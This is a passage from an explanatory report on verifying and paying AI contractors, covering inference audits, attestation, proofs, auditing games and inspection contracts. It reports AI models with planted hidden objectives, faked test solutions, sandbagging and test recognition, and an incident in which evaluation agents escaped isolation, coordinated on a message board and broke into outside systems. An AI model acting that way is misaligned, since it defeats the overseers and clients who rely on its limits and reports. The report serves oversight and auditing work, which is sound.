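With Llama 3 70B, this gap, which can range from 0 to 1, exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of the steps in honest 16-bit runs. The share rose to 1.7% with 8-bit arithmetic and 11% when the much smaller 8B model replaced the 70B model. Guo and colleagues set the alarm so that fewer than one honest request in 100,000 should trigger it. They had to estimate that rate from a fitted curve because none of the few thousand honest requests they tested triggered the alarm. At this setting, auditing a single request detected a smaller model 42% to 99% of the time and 8-bit arithmetic 1.3% to 10.3% of the time.

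Even at the low detection rates, repeated audits make an alarm increasingly likely. The table shows how many audited requests are needed for a 95% chance of at least one alarm, using the lowest detection rate for each kind of cheating.

| Illustration | Provider cheats on every request | Provider cheats on one request in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, 42% detection | 6 | 70 |
| 8-bit arithmetic, 1.3% detection | 229 | about 2,300 |

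Keeping the records slowed the provider's service by 1% or less. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original reply, which hardly matters to a provider that serves billions of requests a day and proves a few thousand. It would matter to the research firm, because if the firm sends one request per supplier, six proofs take at least as long as 2,400 replies, or six times the manufacturer's whole job. Random audits therefore suit a contractor that runs the same model for many clients and can spread the proving time over all of them.

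The principal has to trust the auditor, and the audit works only if the provider cannot tell the auditor's requests from a customer's. Guo and colleagues say their design needs no trusted hardware, but their prototype produced its proofs inside a protected Intel processor, so for now the principal must trust the chip as well. They also prove that the same test covers inflated token counts, though they ran no separate experiment on this. A verified token count would help a principal who pays the computing bill herself.

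### Attested hardware

Some processors can block even the machine's operator from accessing a region of memory. When a program starts in that region, the processor hashes it and signs the hash with a key tied to the chip. The principal checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the hash with that of the program she or her auditor approved. Her connection must also end inside the protected region, because otherwise the contractor could run the approved program but send her answers from another program.

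Attestation can cover every request, so it suits a single job of 400 names better than random audits do. Guo and colleagues cite a slowdown of about 20% on Nvidia's H100, which supports attestation. If computing costs rise in proportion, attestation adds 0.6 to the bill of 3 in the base example. A perfect inspection in that example can be worth up to 3. But the contractor needs the right hardware. Guo and colleagues point out that only certain Nvidia chips support attestation, and that a company using Google's or Amazon's own processors would face a costly redesign.

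Ordinary processors with protected memory are easier to find but far slower. Training a small image model entirely inside one took Jin and colleagues 211 seconds instead of 7. Larger language models did not fit in the memory, so the team's method loads only a few layers at a time.

The principal must trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken the chip's protection. Jin and colleagues leave attacks on that protection out of their analysis. Assuming the protection is intact is riskier when the contractor owns the machine and can open the case, so a principal with a lot at stake should ask for the AI agent to run in a third party's data centre.

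She also has to know what the hash includes. If the research firm's AI agent calls a model on another company's servers, attestation of the firm's own machine identifies the code that makes the call but doesn't show which model responds.

### Proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof allows the contractor to show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it, such as the model's weights. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, builds the proof one layer at a time:

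1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like the hash described above.
2. It runs the model and commits to the numbers that leave each layer.
3. For each layer, it proves that those numbers follow from the previous layer's numbers and the committed weights.
4. The client verifies every proof and checks that each layer starts from the commitment with which the one before it ended.

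The provider would have to forge a proof or break a commitment to pass off another model's output. Wang puts the chance of this at about 3 × 10⁻³⁷ for a model with 32 layers. The client relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and needs no trusted chip or auditor. The proofs for a 12-layer model take up about 83 kilobytes.

The obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proofs. The largest complete layer Wang measured had a width of 128 numbers, and proving it took 94 seconds on an ordinary processor. For the small version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 12 layers of width 768, Wang projects about 14 minutes per proof on one graphics processor and about 2 minutes on twelve. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) cites around 15 minutes per proof with an earlier system for models with up to 13 billion parameters.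 At that speed, one proof for each of the 400 suppliers would take 100 hours.

The contractor must also serve a version of the model that the proof system can handle. Wang replaced some functions with lookup tables, which barely changed the predictions in his tests. The secrecy is one-sided, because the contractor still sees the client's prompts in plain text.

Anchuri and colleagues' method is faster but gives a weaker guarantee. The provider commits to the weights and to the value of every neuron during the run. The client picks an output neuron at random and recomputes its value from the neurons that feed into it. She then repeats the check on one of those neurons, and so on back to the input. Every such path crosses the late layers, which are often the only place a substitute model can be detected. Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking single neurons anywhere in the network,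 but a substitute would usually pass a check in an early layer.

Producing this evidence takes milliseconds instead of minutes. In tests on image classifiers and Llama-2-7B, no substitute that behaved very differently from the claimed model passed. The formal guarantee covers only this kind of cheating, in which the provider runs a substantially different model and hands over that model's record. A provider could instead run the right language model and then alter its output. Anchuri and colleagues failed at every forgery they tried, but they leave a general guarantee for language models as an open problem.

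If a manufacturer suspects the research firm of saving on computing, the weaker guarantee covers the most obvious way to do it. It would not reassure her if she feared that the firm might clear a friend's company. The firm may also object, because the manufacturer sees some of the weights along each path.

### Tests on the output alone

Even without cooperation, the principal can send questions and study the answers. Language models are bad at picking things at random, and their biases differ. When Bruckner repeatedly asked models for a random number between 1 and 100, one Qwen model answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. Putting ten such requests to 165 models in four languages cost him $34 in total.

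To check a claim, the tester compares the spread of answers with that of a trusted copy of the same model. Using all 40 combinations of request and language, Bruckner could set a threshold at which the test wrongly rejected true claims and wrongly accepted false ones at the same rate, 7.3%. With eight combinations, or about 120 questions, both rates were 10.6%. The false claims all involved a different model, so these rates do not measure how well the test detects a quantised copy. Bruckner also excluded models that always reason before they answer, because the test requires a direct reply.

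Zhang, Zhang and Qin use similar questions in a test called IRIS, which can also detect a provider that substitutes another model on only some requests. They mixed answers from 17 commercial models to imitate a provider that sent 30% of requests to a different model. With 80 questions, the test detected this 85% of the time and flagged 1.7% of honest providers. The 85% applies to the 218 of 272 model pairs that the test could tell apart well enough. Many of the other pairs were closely related models, and a smaller model from the same family is a natural choice for a contractor who wants to save money.

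A low rate of false alarms can still mean many false accusations. Suppose 50 of 1,000 contractors cheat in this way. The test would flag about 43 of the cheaters and about 16 of the 950 honest contractors, so more than a quarter of the accused would be innocent.

Output tests require less from the contractor than the other methods, but they still require a trusted copy of the model for comparison and a way to question the model that does the work. If the research firm trained its own model, the only copy comes from the firm. A manufacturer who receives a finished list cannot ask the model for a random number, and if the firm opens a separate test channel, it can run the good model there and use the cheap one for the job.

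### Honest contractors who fail the test

A contractor can change how a model answers without changing the model. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, tested how this affects audits of coding agents. They ran Qwen3.5-27B honestly in nine ordinary configurations, differing in things like system prompt, reasoning mode, precision and stored project notes, and applied six published tests, each with a target of at most 5% false alarms. Every test falsely flagged the honest provider in at least one configuration. Three, including IRIS, did so in every audit when the provider had switched reasoning off.

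When Lu and colleagues compared their own measurements with a single reference configuration, the average rate of false alarms rose from 23.7% to 37.0% as they went from one batch of tasks to four. The test is designed to detect any difference in behaviour from the reference, and a larger sample makes it easier to detect the difference caused by an honest provider's use of another system prompt. Widening the tolerance does not solve the problem, because some permitted changes altered the agent's behaviour more than some cheap substitutes did.

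Their remedy is to write the permitted configurations into the claim. The tester first records how the genuine model behaves in each one, and rejects the claim only if no single permitted configuration explains all the evidence. The false-alarm rate was consistent with the 5% target in all 18 combinations of model, agent software and tasks. With a threshold that flagged 1% of honest audits, the test caught 97% of substitutes on average. It did worst on models made by blending the claimed weights with those of a closely related model.

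This check is only as good as the list of permitted configurations. Zhang, Zhang and Qin treat a change in reasoning effort as harmless because a provider that charges by the token gains nothing from it. But the research firm charges a fixed fee, so it profits from every token it saves. Switching off reasoning, or adding an instruction to stop at the first search result, may be the easiest way for it to shirk. A contract that permits "any reasonable system prompt" protects an honest firm from false accusations, but it also protects a firm that shirks in these ways.

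### What the check has to cover

Each of these methods supports claims only about what it measures. For example, in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an auditor trains a small add-on for each approved model with the provider's help. The add-on makes the model favour certain words when it summarises its reasoning, and the auditor can later recognise this pattern with a secret key. If the provider generates the summary and the answer separately, a genuine summary can accompany an answer from a cheaper model, and the paper makes no claim about the answer in that case.

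An AI agent has many more parts than a summary and an answer. A principal should examine all of them before accepting a check as complete.

| Component | How a contractor could save or cheat | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Use a smaller or older model | Spot checks, attestation or a proof; output tests unless the models are close relatives |
| Numerical precision | Use 8-bit arithmetic | Many audited requests, or attestation |
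| Reasoning mode and token limits | Cut the reasoning short | Attestation that includes the settings |
| System prompt and memory | Add "stop at the first source" | Attestation that includes both, or a proof for which the principal sees the full input |
| Tools and data | Replace the paid database with a free search | Records signed by the database's owner |
| Routing | Send some requests to a cheaper model | A check on every request, or audits the contractor cannot recognise |
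| Editing after the model has answered | Delete a name from the list | Attested code up to the point of delivery |

Most of the research concerns the first two rows, because it grew out of disputes over paid access to models. For a delegated job, the middle rows may matter more. The research firm could run the promised weights at full precision and still do careless work because of one line in the prompt. Even a check that covers every row only identifies the program, and doesn't establish how well it will do the job.

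### Choosing a method

1. Set a limit on what the check may cost, after allowing for any deposit the contractor has posted.
2. Write the permitted version of each component into the contract, and keep the list short. A contractor who wants the freedom to change the prompt or the reasoning mode should say so before signing.
3. Find out who runs the model. If the contractor rents it from a large provider that offers no attestation or proofs, the principal can ask for the work to go through an account in her own name. The provider's usage records then come straight to her, although she has to trust the provider.
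4. If the contractor offers no cooperation beyond answering questions, use output tests and send them through the same channel as the real work. Repeat the test with new questions after an alarm, and treat a second alarm as grounds for demanding records. The error rates are too high for an automatic penalty.
5. If the contractor handles a large volume of requests and will keep records, ask for random audits, and have someone the contractor does not know send the requests.
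6. For a small job, or one that depends on the prompt and tools, ask for attested hardware in a third party's data centre. Have an auditor confirm that the hash covers the settings as well as the weights.
7. Keep zero-knowledge proofs for small models and single decisions that can wait several minutes, where the stake is high and the principal is unwilling to trust a chip. If the only worry is a cheaper model and the contractor will reveal some of its weights, the sampled-path check gives a weaker assurance in milliseconds.

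## Predicting behaviour from source code or weights

A principal who has confirmed which program is running still has to predict how it will behave. How well she can do that depends on how much of the program is ordinary code rather than model weights.

### What a reader can prove from short code

Suppose the research firm's AI agent is only twenty lines of ordinary code. It looks up each supplier in a sanctions database and flags those whose names match an entry. A programmer who reads the code can prove that it looks up every name exactly once and contacts no server except the database's. These proofs hold for any list of suppliers, including lists nobody has tried.

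The code would miss a sanctioned company that spells its name differently, so the firm might hand the comparison to a language model that answers only yes or no. The two proofs still hold, because ordinary code controls the lookups and the connections. But nobody can prove by reading the weights that the model will recognise a Turkish company under its English name. Hadfield and Koh contrast the interpretable algorithms of early AI systems with today's language models, which have hundreds of billions of parameters. Reading 100 billion parameters at one a second would take over 3,000 years.

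A principal who wants guarantees should therefore ask the contractor to put as much of the job as possible into ordinary code and use the model only where the job needs judgement.

### Rice's theorem

Predicting behaviour from ordinary code has limits too. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no method can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. "Behaviour" here means what a program does when it runs, not how its text reads.

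To see why, suppose someone had a checker that could always tell whether a program will send the supplier list to an outside server.

1. Take any program A.
2. Write a new program that first runs A with its connections blocked, and then sends the list.
3. The new program sends the list if A eventually finishes, and never sends it if A runs forever.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether A finishes.

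Alan Turing had already shown in 1936 that no method can decide this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

The theorem does not prevent a principal from proving properties of particular programs, such as the twenty lines above. She can also use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know" and reject any program it cannot clear. She will reject some good programs, but every program she accepts will have the property.

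The contract can also require a restricted programming language, such as one where every loop has a maximum length. Or it can require the contractor to supply the proof, as Ciliberto and colleagues propose for individual operations.

If a program has a limited number of possible inputs and must stop within a set time, the principal can try every input. A routine that takes a two-letter country code and a yes-or-no setting has 1,352 possible inputs, which a computer can test in seconds. A language model with a fixed maximum input does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token, so Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to it, but it has too many possible inputs to test. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens.

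A hash can easily show that a program's text is identical to that of an approved program, but no algorithm can decide in general whether two different programs always behave alike. This limit matters for AI agents that read each other's programs before acting.

### How well auditors find hidden behaviour

Without proofs, auditors have to look for evidence. They can question the model, and if they have the weights, they can also study its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it runs. To measure how well this works, researchers run auditing games, in which one team plants a behaviour in a model and another team tries to find it.

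In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and gave it to four teams of people to investigate. Three of the teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The AI developer Anthropic later used the same exercise to test AI auditors. In its *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, an auditor that could chat with the model, study its activations and search its training data succeeded in 13% of runs. Combining the findings of many auditors raised this to 42%. These results may be too favourable, because Anthropic also used the exercise to develop the auditor.

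A contractor is less likely to provide training data than weights, and if it uses another company's model, it may have no training data to provide. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that better suits the access a principal is likely to have. It uses two modified copies of the model. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other rebuilds the activation from that text alone. Anthropic trains both copies to make the rebuilt activation as accurate as possible, which also tends to make the text more informative.

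With a natural language autoencoder and no training data, an AI auditor found the hidden motivation behind the model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, in 12% to 15% of runs. With other tools, it succeeded in less than 3%. The autoencoder's output sometimes includes false details, and it runs to hundreds of tokens for each activation, so reading every token of a long job would take a lot of compute. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reduces the number of false claims, but also finds that longer training can make the tool worse at some auditing tasks.

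These results all concern one planted objective. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. Their auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It could write 25,000 tokens per investigation and then make ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was correct.

With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which needs no access to the weights, raised this to 58.0% by having a helper model write many different openings for the target to continue. Tools that use activations helped only on some of the easier models, where they raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the strongest training against confession, they lowered the success rate by almost 4 percentage points. More capable auditors may make better use of activation-based tools.

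Some of the planted behaviours resemble things a contractor might want. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. An activation tool pointed to programming problems, but the auditors asked only general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. Another model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally, much as a dishonest research firm's AI agent might clear a friend's company and check the rest properly. No activation tool helped the auditors find this behaviour, but a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation exposed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model.

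In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute came closest to studying shirking itself. They tested whether auditors could find models that performed below their ability. In the main game, two of the five models did this, and the other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

The auditing team of three or four people spent 160 person-hours on the five models and could study their activations. They judged one model correctly, missed one that was underperforming, and wrongly accused all three honest ones. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they got two of five right. Auditors had judged most of the simple models correctly in an easier trial game, so the results depend on how hard the other side tries to deceive them.

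Training an underperforming model on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored its full performance every time. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. A principal who is allowed to train the contractor's model may therefore find it easier to correct underperformance than to prove it. Taylor and colleagues warn that models that underperform for other reasons may be harder to correct than the ones built for their study.

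The audit is also expensive for a single job. Its first 160 hours come to 32 hours per model. If one unit in the base example is $1,000, success is worth $20,000 and a perfect inspection is worth at most $3,000. At $100 an hour, 32 hours would cost $3,200. The audit would make financial sense only if it were far more accurate and the principal could spread its cost over several jobs done by the same program.

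Better tools may never completely solve the problem of predicting behaviour from source code or weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can find some behaviours planted in certain simple kinds of model, even with full access to the model.

### When the owner has full access

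OpenAI had far more access to its own models than any client would get, but in July 2026 it did not foresee what they would do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had been communicating.

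In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, along with internet access that OpenAI had not permitted. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about activity that staff traced to the message board, but they decided the evaluation could continue. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the earlier observations were.

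After the incident, OpenAI used what it had learned to improve its monitoring, then searched its training records. It found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. This pattern was much easier to find after the incident because OpenAI knew what to look for.

The behaviour in this case may still have been predictable. OpenAI failed to foresee it despite having the weights and the training records, but staff also had evidence that they did not put together, and the company was running the evaluation to find out what the models could do. The evaluation used weaker safeguards than OpenAI uses for customers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe while it was in progress.

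### Inputs, memory and tools

Even a perfect understanding of the program would not be enough to predict an AI agent's behaviour, because that behaviour also depends on the agent's inputs. Before the July incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board during the incident. An audit that used only solvable tasks could easily have missed the problem. The manufacturer should likewise test the research firm's AI agent on suppliers with no available filings, and see whether it reports that they are missing or invents an answer.

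Other agents can also affect an agent's behaviour. OpenAI found that its agents took on goals from one another's messages and did not always distrust instructions from their peers. The research firm's AI agent will also read websites and documents written by strangers, including some of the suppliers it is checking. An auditor who inspects the program in March cannot know what those websites and documents will contain in June.

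If the AI agent keeps notes between jobs, it starts its fiftieth job with different information than it had for its first, even though its weights are unchanged. Its tools can also change. If the sanctions database starts returning only the first ten matches, the same program will miss companies it used to find. Hadfield and Koh add that hidden system prompts and filters alter what users receive from a model. Many language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different actions, and an auditor can at best estimate how often the agent will take a given action.

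Tests are unusual inputs, and a model may behave differently when it recognises one. Anthropic used its text tool on Claude's activations and found signs that it recognised a test on 26% of problems in a popular coding test, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations that users had shared for training. The tool makes mistakes, and recognising a test does not necessarily change the model's answer. Still, a principal should make her test jobs look like real ones and, if possible, mix them with real work.

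### Restricting actions instead of predicting them

The principal may not need to predict the model's decisions if she can limit their effects. The model proposes an action, and a short piece of ordinary code checks it against a list of permitted actions before it is carried out. For the supplier check, the list might allow the AI agent to search the sanctions database, read company filings and write to one results file. The principal can prove properties of this code even if she knows nothing about the weights.

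A list of permitted actions also protects her against actions she has not thought of. For example, it stops the mass email to suppliers that cost the manufacturer 500 despite the deposit, because sending email is not on the list. A list of forbidden actions would stop the email only if someone had thought to include it.

The restriction can make the AI agent less useful. Suppose that removing general web access lowers the chance of success under high effort from 0.80 to 0.75. If success is worth 20, this lowers the expected value of each job by 1. If a loss of 500 is possible only with web access, the restriction is worthwhile when the chance of that loss is above 1 in 500 per job. The principal only has to judge whether the risk is above that level, which is easier than estimating it exactly.

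Restrictions work only if the code enforces them properly. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated, but they misused a service OpenAI provided for installing software. A permitted action can have effects its designer did not expect, so a proof about the checking code is not enough if the service behind it has a flaw. OpenAI responded with stricter limits on internet access, more isolated environments and more monitoring of the models' written reasoning. The plan in its technical report combines several layers of protection so that a single failure won't necessarily let an agent out.

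Goldwasser and colleagues also call for remedies that do not depend on detecting planted behaviour. Restrictions are one such remedy for harmful actions, but they do little about careless work. The proofs that Ciliberto and colleagues propose have the same limitation, so the principal needs another way to detect low effort.

### Justifying a detection probability

The detection probability, d, is the chance that an inspection catches a contractor who has shirked. How useful d is to the principal depends on how the contract uses it, but she first needs an estimate she can trust. The most direct way to get one is to have someone plant the kind of shirking she is worried about in copies of the program and count how many of those copies the inspector catches.

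A few trials are not enough to estimate how often an inspector detects a problem. In the first phase of Taylor and colleagues' main game, auditors caught one of two underperforming models. At 95% confidence, this is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%, and Taylor and colleagues say that their game is too small to estimate the rate. Even an inspector who finds every planted case needs a fairly large number of trials to show that their detection rate is high.

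| Illustration: planted cases, all found | Lowest d that this supports at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.86 |
| 59 | 0.95 |

The inspector must also examine honest programs without knowing which ones are honest. An inspector who accuses every contractor has a detection probability of 1 but doesn't help the principal identify the honest ones. All 56 models in *AuditBench* had a planted behaviour, so its success rates don't measure how often the auditor would accuse an honest contractor.

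An average detection rate can also mislead, because the contractor chooses how to shirk. Suppose the contractor has two equally profitable ways to shirk, and the inspector always detects the first and never the second. The average detection rate is 0.5, but a contractor who knows this will choose the second way and face a d of 0. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, the auditor, using chat alone, found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found one model's scepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16. The principal should use the detection rate for the method that would tempt the contractor most. Repeating the inspection will not help if the inspector never finds that method.

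She also cannot use an auditing tool's own confidence as d. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) examines models that answer questions about another model's activations. An auditor looking for an unknown objective has no known examples for checking whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The confidence scores can still help her decide which answers to check by hand first.

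For ordinary careless work, the principal can estimate d without looking at the weights. Suppose trials show that the careful configuration misses 5% of sanctioned companies and the cheap one misses 30%. The manufacturer hides 20 known sanctioned companies among the 400 names and treats more than three misses as evidence of shirking. If the misses are independent, this test flags the cheap configuration 89% of the time and wrongly flags the careful one about 2% of the time. So d is 0.89, provided that the firm cannot recognise the test names and the other names are about as difficult.

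That figure applies only to missed companies and provides no evidence about whether the firm leaked the list. For leaks, the principal can rely on a proof that the surrounding code blocks outside connections, together with attestation that this code is running. The hardware and the permitted services remain uncertain, but a security specialist can test them. If she fears that the contractor has hidden a behaviour in the weights, current audits do not justify any particular value of d, so she should write the contract as if d were zero.

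## Paying for effort that can be verified

A principal who trusts her estimate of the detection probability can use it to design the payment rule. The contractor in the base example has no money to lose, so she cannot fine it for shirking, but she can refuse to pay. Suppose she pays s if the job succeeds and her inspection finds no shirking, and nothing otherwise. Assume for now that inspections are free and never mistake honest work for shirking.

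### What an imperfect inspection saves

High effort costs the contractor 3 and earns s with probability 0.8. Low effort costs nothing, succeeds with probability 0.5 and escapes detection with probability 1 − d. The contractor therefore works hard if

0.8s − 3 ≥ 0.5(1 − d)s

This requires s to be at least 3 / (0.3 + 0.5d). A hard-working contractor collects that sum in 80% of jobs, so its expected pay is

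2.4 / (0.3 + 0.5d)

| Illustration: detection probability d | Pay after success | Expected pay | Contractor's rent | Principal's gain from high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 8.00 | 5.00 | 8.00 |
| 0.2 | 7.50 | 6.00 | 3.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.5 | 5.45 | 4.36 | 1.36 | 11.64 |
| 0.8 | 4.29 | 3.43 | 0.43 | 12.57 |
| 1 | 3.75 | 3.00 | 0 | 13.00 |

The principal can always get 10 from low effort, so an inspector with d below 0.2 adds nothing to her gain. Above that level, increases in d add the most when d is still low. An inspector who catches half of all shirking adds 1.64, more than half of the 3 that a perfect inspector would add.

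Wrongly rejecting honest work also costs the principal money. If the inspector rejects 10% of honest work, an honest contractor collects its pay in 72% of jobs instead of 80%, so the principal has to offer more to keep it honest. At d = 0.5, expected pay rises from 4.36 to 4.60. High effort is then worth buying only when d is above 0.28. An inspector who rejects honest and careless work equally often saves her nothing, because expected pay stays at 8.

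The test with 20 hidden company names does well by this measure. Its d of 0.89 and false-alarm rate of about 2% give an expected pay of 3.23. The manufacturer would keep 12.77 before subtracting the cost of the test, close to the 13 it would keep with a perfect inspection.

These figures assume that inspection is as likely to catch shirking in a successful job as in a failed one. Failed jobs already go unpaid, so if an inspector with a d of 0.5 caught only the careless jobs that failed anyway, expected pay would still be 8. The principal should therefore measure d on careless work that looks successful.

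### Costly and random inspection

If an inspection costs 3, inspecting every job leaves the principal with 13 − 3 = 10, no more than she gets from careless work. But she only needs to inspect successes, which costs 2.4 per job on average and leaves her with 10.6.

She can also inspect a random sample of successes. If the inspection is perfect and the contractor knows how often she will inspect, that frequency replaces d in the formula.

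| Illustration: cost of one perfect inspection | Gain from inspecting every job | Gain from inspecting every success | Gain from inspecting successes at the best frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.2 | 12.2 (all of them) |
| 3 | 10.0 | 10.6 | 10.65 (81%) |
| 4 | 9.0 | 9.8 | 10.08 (62%) |

At a cost of 4, only random inspection, of the three, beats accepting low effort, and the gain is small. In *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, Fallah and Jordan (2023) studied a principal with a limited inspection budget and several contractors, and also found that the best inspection frequency falls as inspections become more expensive.

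Random inspection can save more when the contractor has more options. *Contracts with Inspections* (Ezra, Leonardi and Russo, 2024) uses the same payment rule and gives an example in which success is worth 1. The best action costs the contractor 0.35 and always succeeds, a mediocre one costs 0.10 and succeeds half the time, and doing nothing succeeds 10% of the time. Checking whether the contractor took the best action costs the principal 0.10.

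Without inspection, the principal has to pay 0.50 for a success and keeps 0.50. If she always inspects, she can pay 0.35 and keeps 0.55. Inspecting at random three times in seven is just enough to deter the mediocre action at the same pay, and she keeps 0.61. Ezra and colleagues also show that the advantage of random over fixed inspection can grow in proportion to the number of actions available to the contractor.

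In an extreme version, the principal could inspect one job in 100, pay 300 if she finds careful work, and pay nothing for the other 99. The contractor's expected pay would be 3 per job, and inspections would cost almost nothing. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, prove that when a principal can promise such payments, there is usually no best contract, because she could always inspect a little less often and promise a little more.

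Few contractors would accept 99 unpaid jobs, and a principal who owes 300 whenever she inspects has a strong reason not to inspect. Ezra and colleagues rule out such contracts by letting the principal withhold pay only if she catches the contractor shirking. Saig and colleagues consider two restrictions, either of which ensures that a best contract exists. One is that an inspection can never raise the payment, and the other is that the principal cannot commit to how often she inspects.

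The second restriction is realistic and can be expensive. Suppose an inspection costs 1, and the principal offers 3.75 after a success and says she will inspect every success. If the contractor believes her, it works hard and she keeps 12.2. But if it always works hard, she pays 1 for each inspection and finds nothing, so she would rather not inspect, and a contractor that expects this will shirk.

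The two sides can reach an equilibrium only if the contractor shirks often enough to make inspection worthwhile. Catching a shirker saves the principal 3.75, so more than a quarter of the successful jobs must have been done carelessly. The contractor then shirks on about 37% of all jobs, and the principal keeps 11.2. In this illustration, the principal gains 1 per job if she can commit to inspecting. A program could bind her to that commitment by choosing jobs to inspect at random, holding the inspector's fee in advance and releasing the payment only after any inspection it has ordered.

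### Inspecting the work in two stages

The principal can also inspect the finished work more closely without access to the contractor's software. In an adaptive contract, Saig and colleagues' main proposal, the principal first looks at a cheap signal of quality and then decides whether to pay for a better one.

Saig and colleagues computed such a contract from data on three OpenAI models answering the same 805 prompts. The cheap signal was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and the expensive one was a human judgement of whether it beat a reference answer by GPT-4. Under the best contract, humans judge only the short answers. The contract pays $0.47 for a short answer that beats the reference and $0.03 for any long answer.

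This is enough to make the provider use GPT-4o, the most expensive of the three models. If an answer that beats the reference is worth $2, the user is left with $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best contract without a second stage. The calculation assumes that the provider can only choose a model, but a real provider that knew the rule could also tell a cheaper model to write shorter answers, and the user would then have to recalculate the payments.

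Saig and colleagues' second case used results from a coding benchmark. The principal runs two tests on the code and can then pay for eight more. When tests are cheap, she should run the extra ones if the code passed both of the first two. When they cost more, she should run them only if the code failed both, which happens less often with a good model. Above a certain price, she should stop after two.

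The cost of inspection can also cancel the entire gain from a job. In another of their examples, good work is worth 2 and costs the contractor 1, and the principal learns nothing about the work without an inspection, which costs 1. She ends up with nothing whether she pays for the inspection or accepts worthless work.

### Evidence the principal cannot prove

So far the principal has been able to act on what she finds, but the research firm's logs may let her observe its effort without letting her verify it. *Moral Hazard and Verifiability* (Hermalin and Katz, 1991) showed that observing effort can still be valuable if the two sides are free to renegotiate.

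Their argument concerns a contractor that dislikes risk. Edlin and Hermalin (2001), in *Implementing the First Best in an Agency Relationship with Renegotiation*, restate it for the case in which the principal sees the action itself. Applied to the supplier check, it works like this:

1. The two firms sign a contract based on something a court can verify later, such as whether an error turns up within ninety days. It pays much more if none does.
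2. The research firm does the work while the manufacturer watches.
3. Before the ninety days are over, the manufacturer offers a fixed sum to replace the risky payment.
4. The research firm accepts if the fixed sum is worth at least as much to it as the risky payment.

Careful work makes the high payment more likely, so the research firm can demand a larger fixed sum if it has worked carefully. The firm therefore still has a reason to be careful, even though it no longer bears any risk.

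Suppose the contractor values a payment at its square root, and would accept a guaranteed 16 for careful work or a guaranteed 9 for careless work. Careful work succeeds with the usual probability of 0.8, and careless work with 0.5. The initial contract pays 21.78 after a success and 1.78 after a failure, which the contractor values at 4.67 and 1.33.

After careful work, the contract gives the contractor an expected utility of 0.8 × 4.67 + 0.2 × 1.33 = 4, the same as a guaranteed payment of 16. After careless work, the expected utility is 3, the same as a guaranteed payment of 9. Once the principal has seen careful work, she can therefore replace the contract with a guaranteed payment of 16. Without renegotiation she would pay 17.78 on average, so she saves 1.78 by observing the work, even though she cannot prove what she saw.

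Renegotiation gains nothing in the base example, where the contractor doesn't mind risk and cannot pay if the job fails. After careful work, a contract that pays 10 for success is worth 8 to that contractor, and it will not give the contract up for less. The contractor therefore keeps its rent of 5, however clearly the principal sees the logs. Before paying for a live view of logs that no court would accept, the principal should find out which of the two kinds of contractor she has.

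The method also depends on how the two sides bargain. Hermalin and Katz's main results assume that one side can make a final offer, and Edlin and Hermalin found a mistake in the proof for other kinds of bargaining. They repaired it under a slightly stronger condition, which holds if the two sides split the gains from renegotiation in fixed proportions. They also give an example in which the method fails because hard work leaves the agent too tired to bargain. This is less of a concern when software does the work, but a contractor that has spent its cash on computing may be in just as weak a bargaining position.

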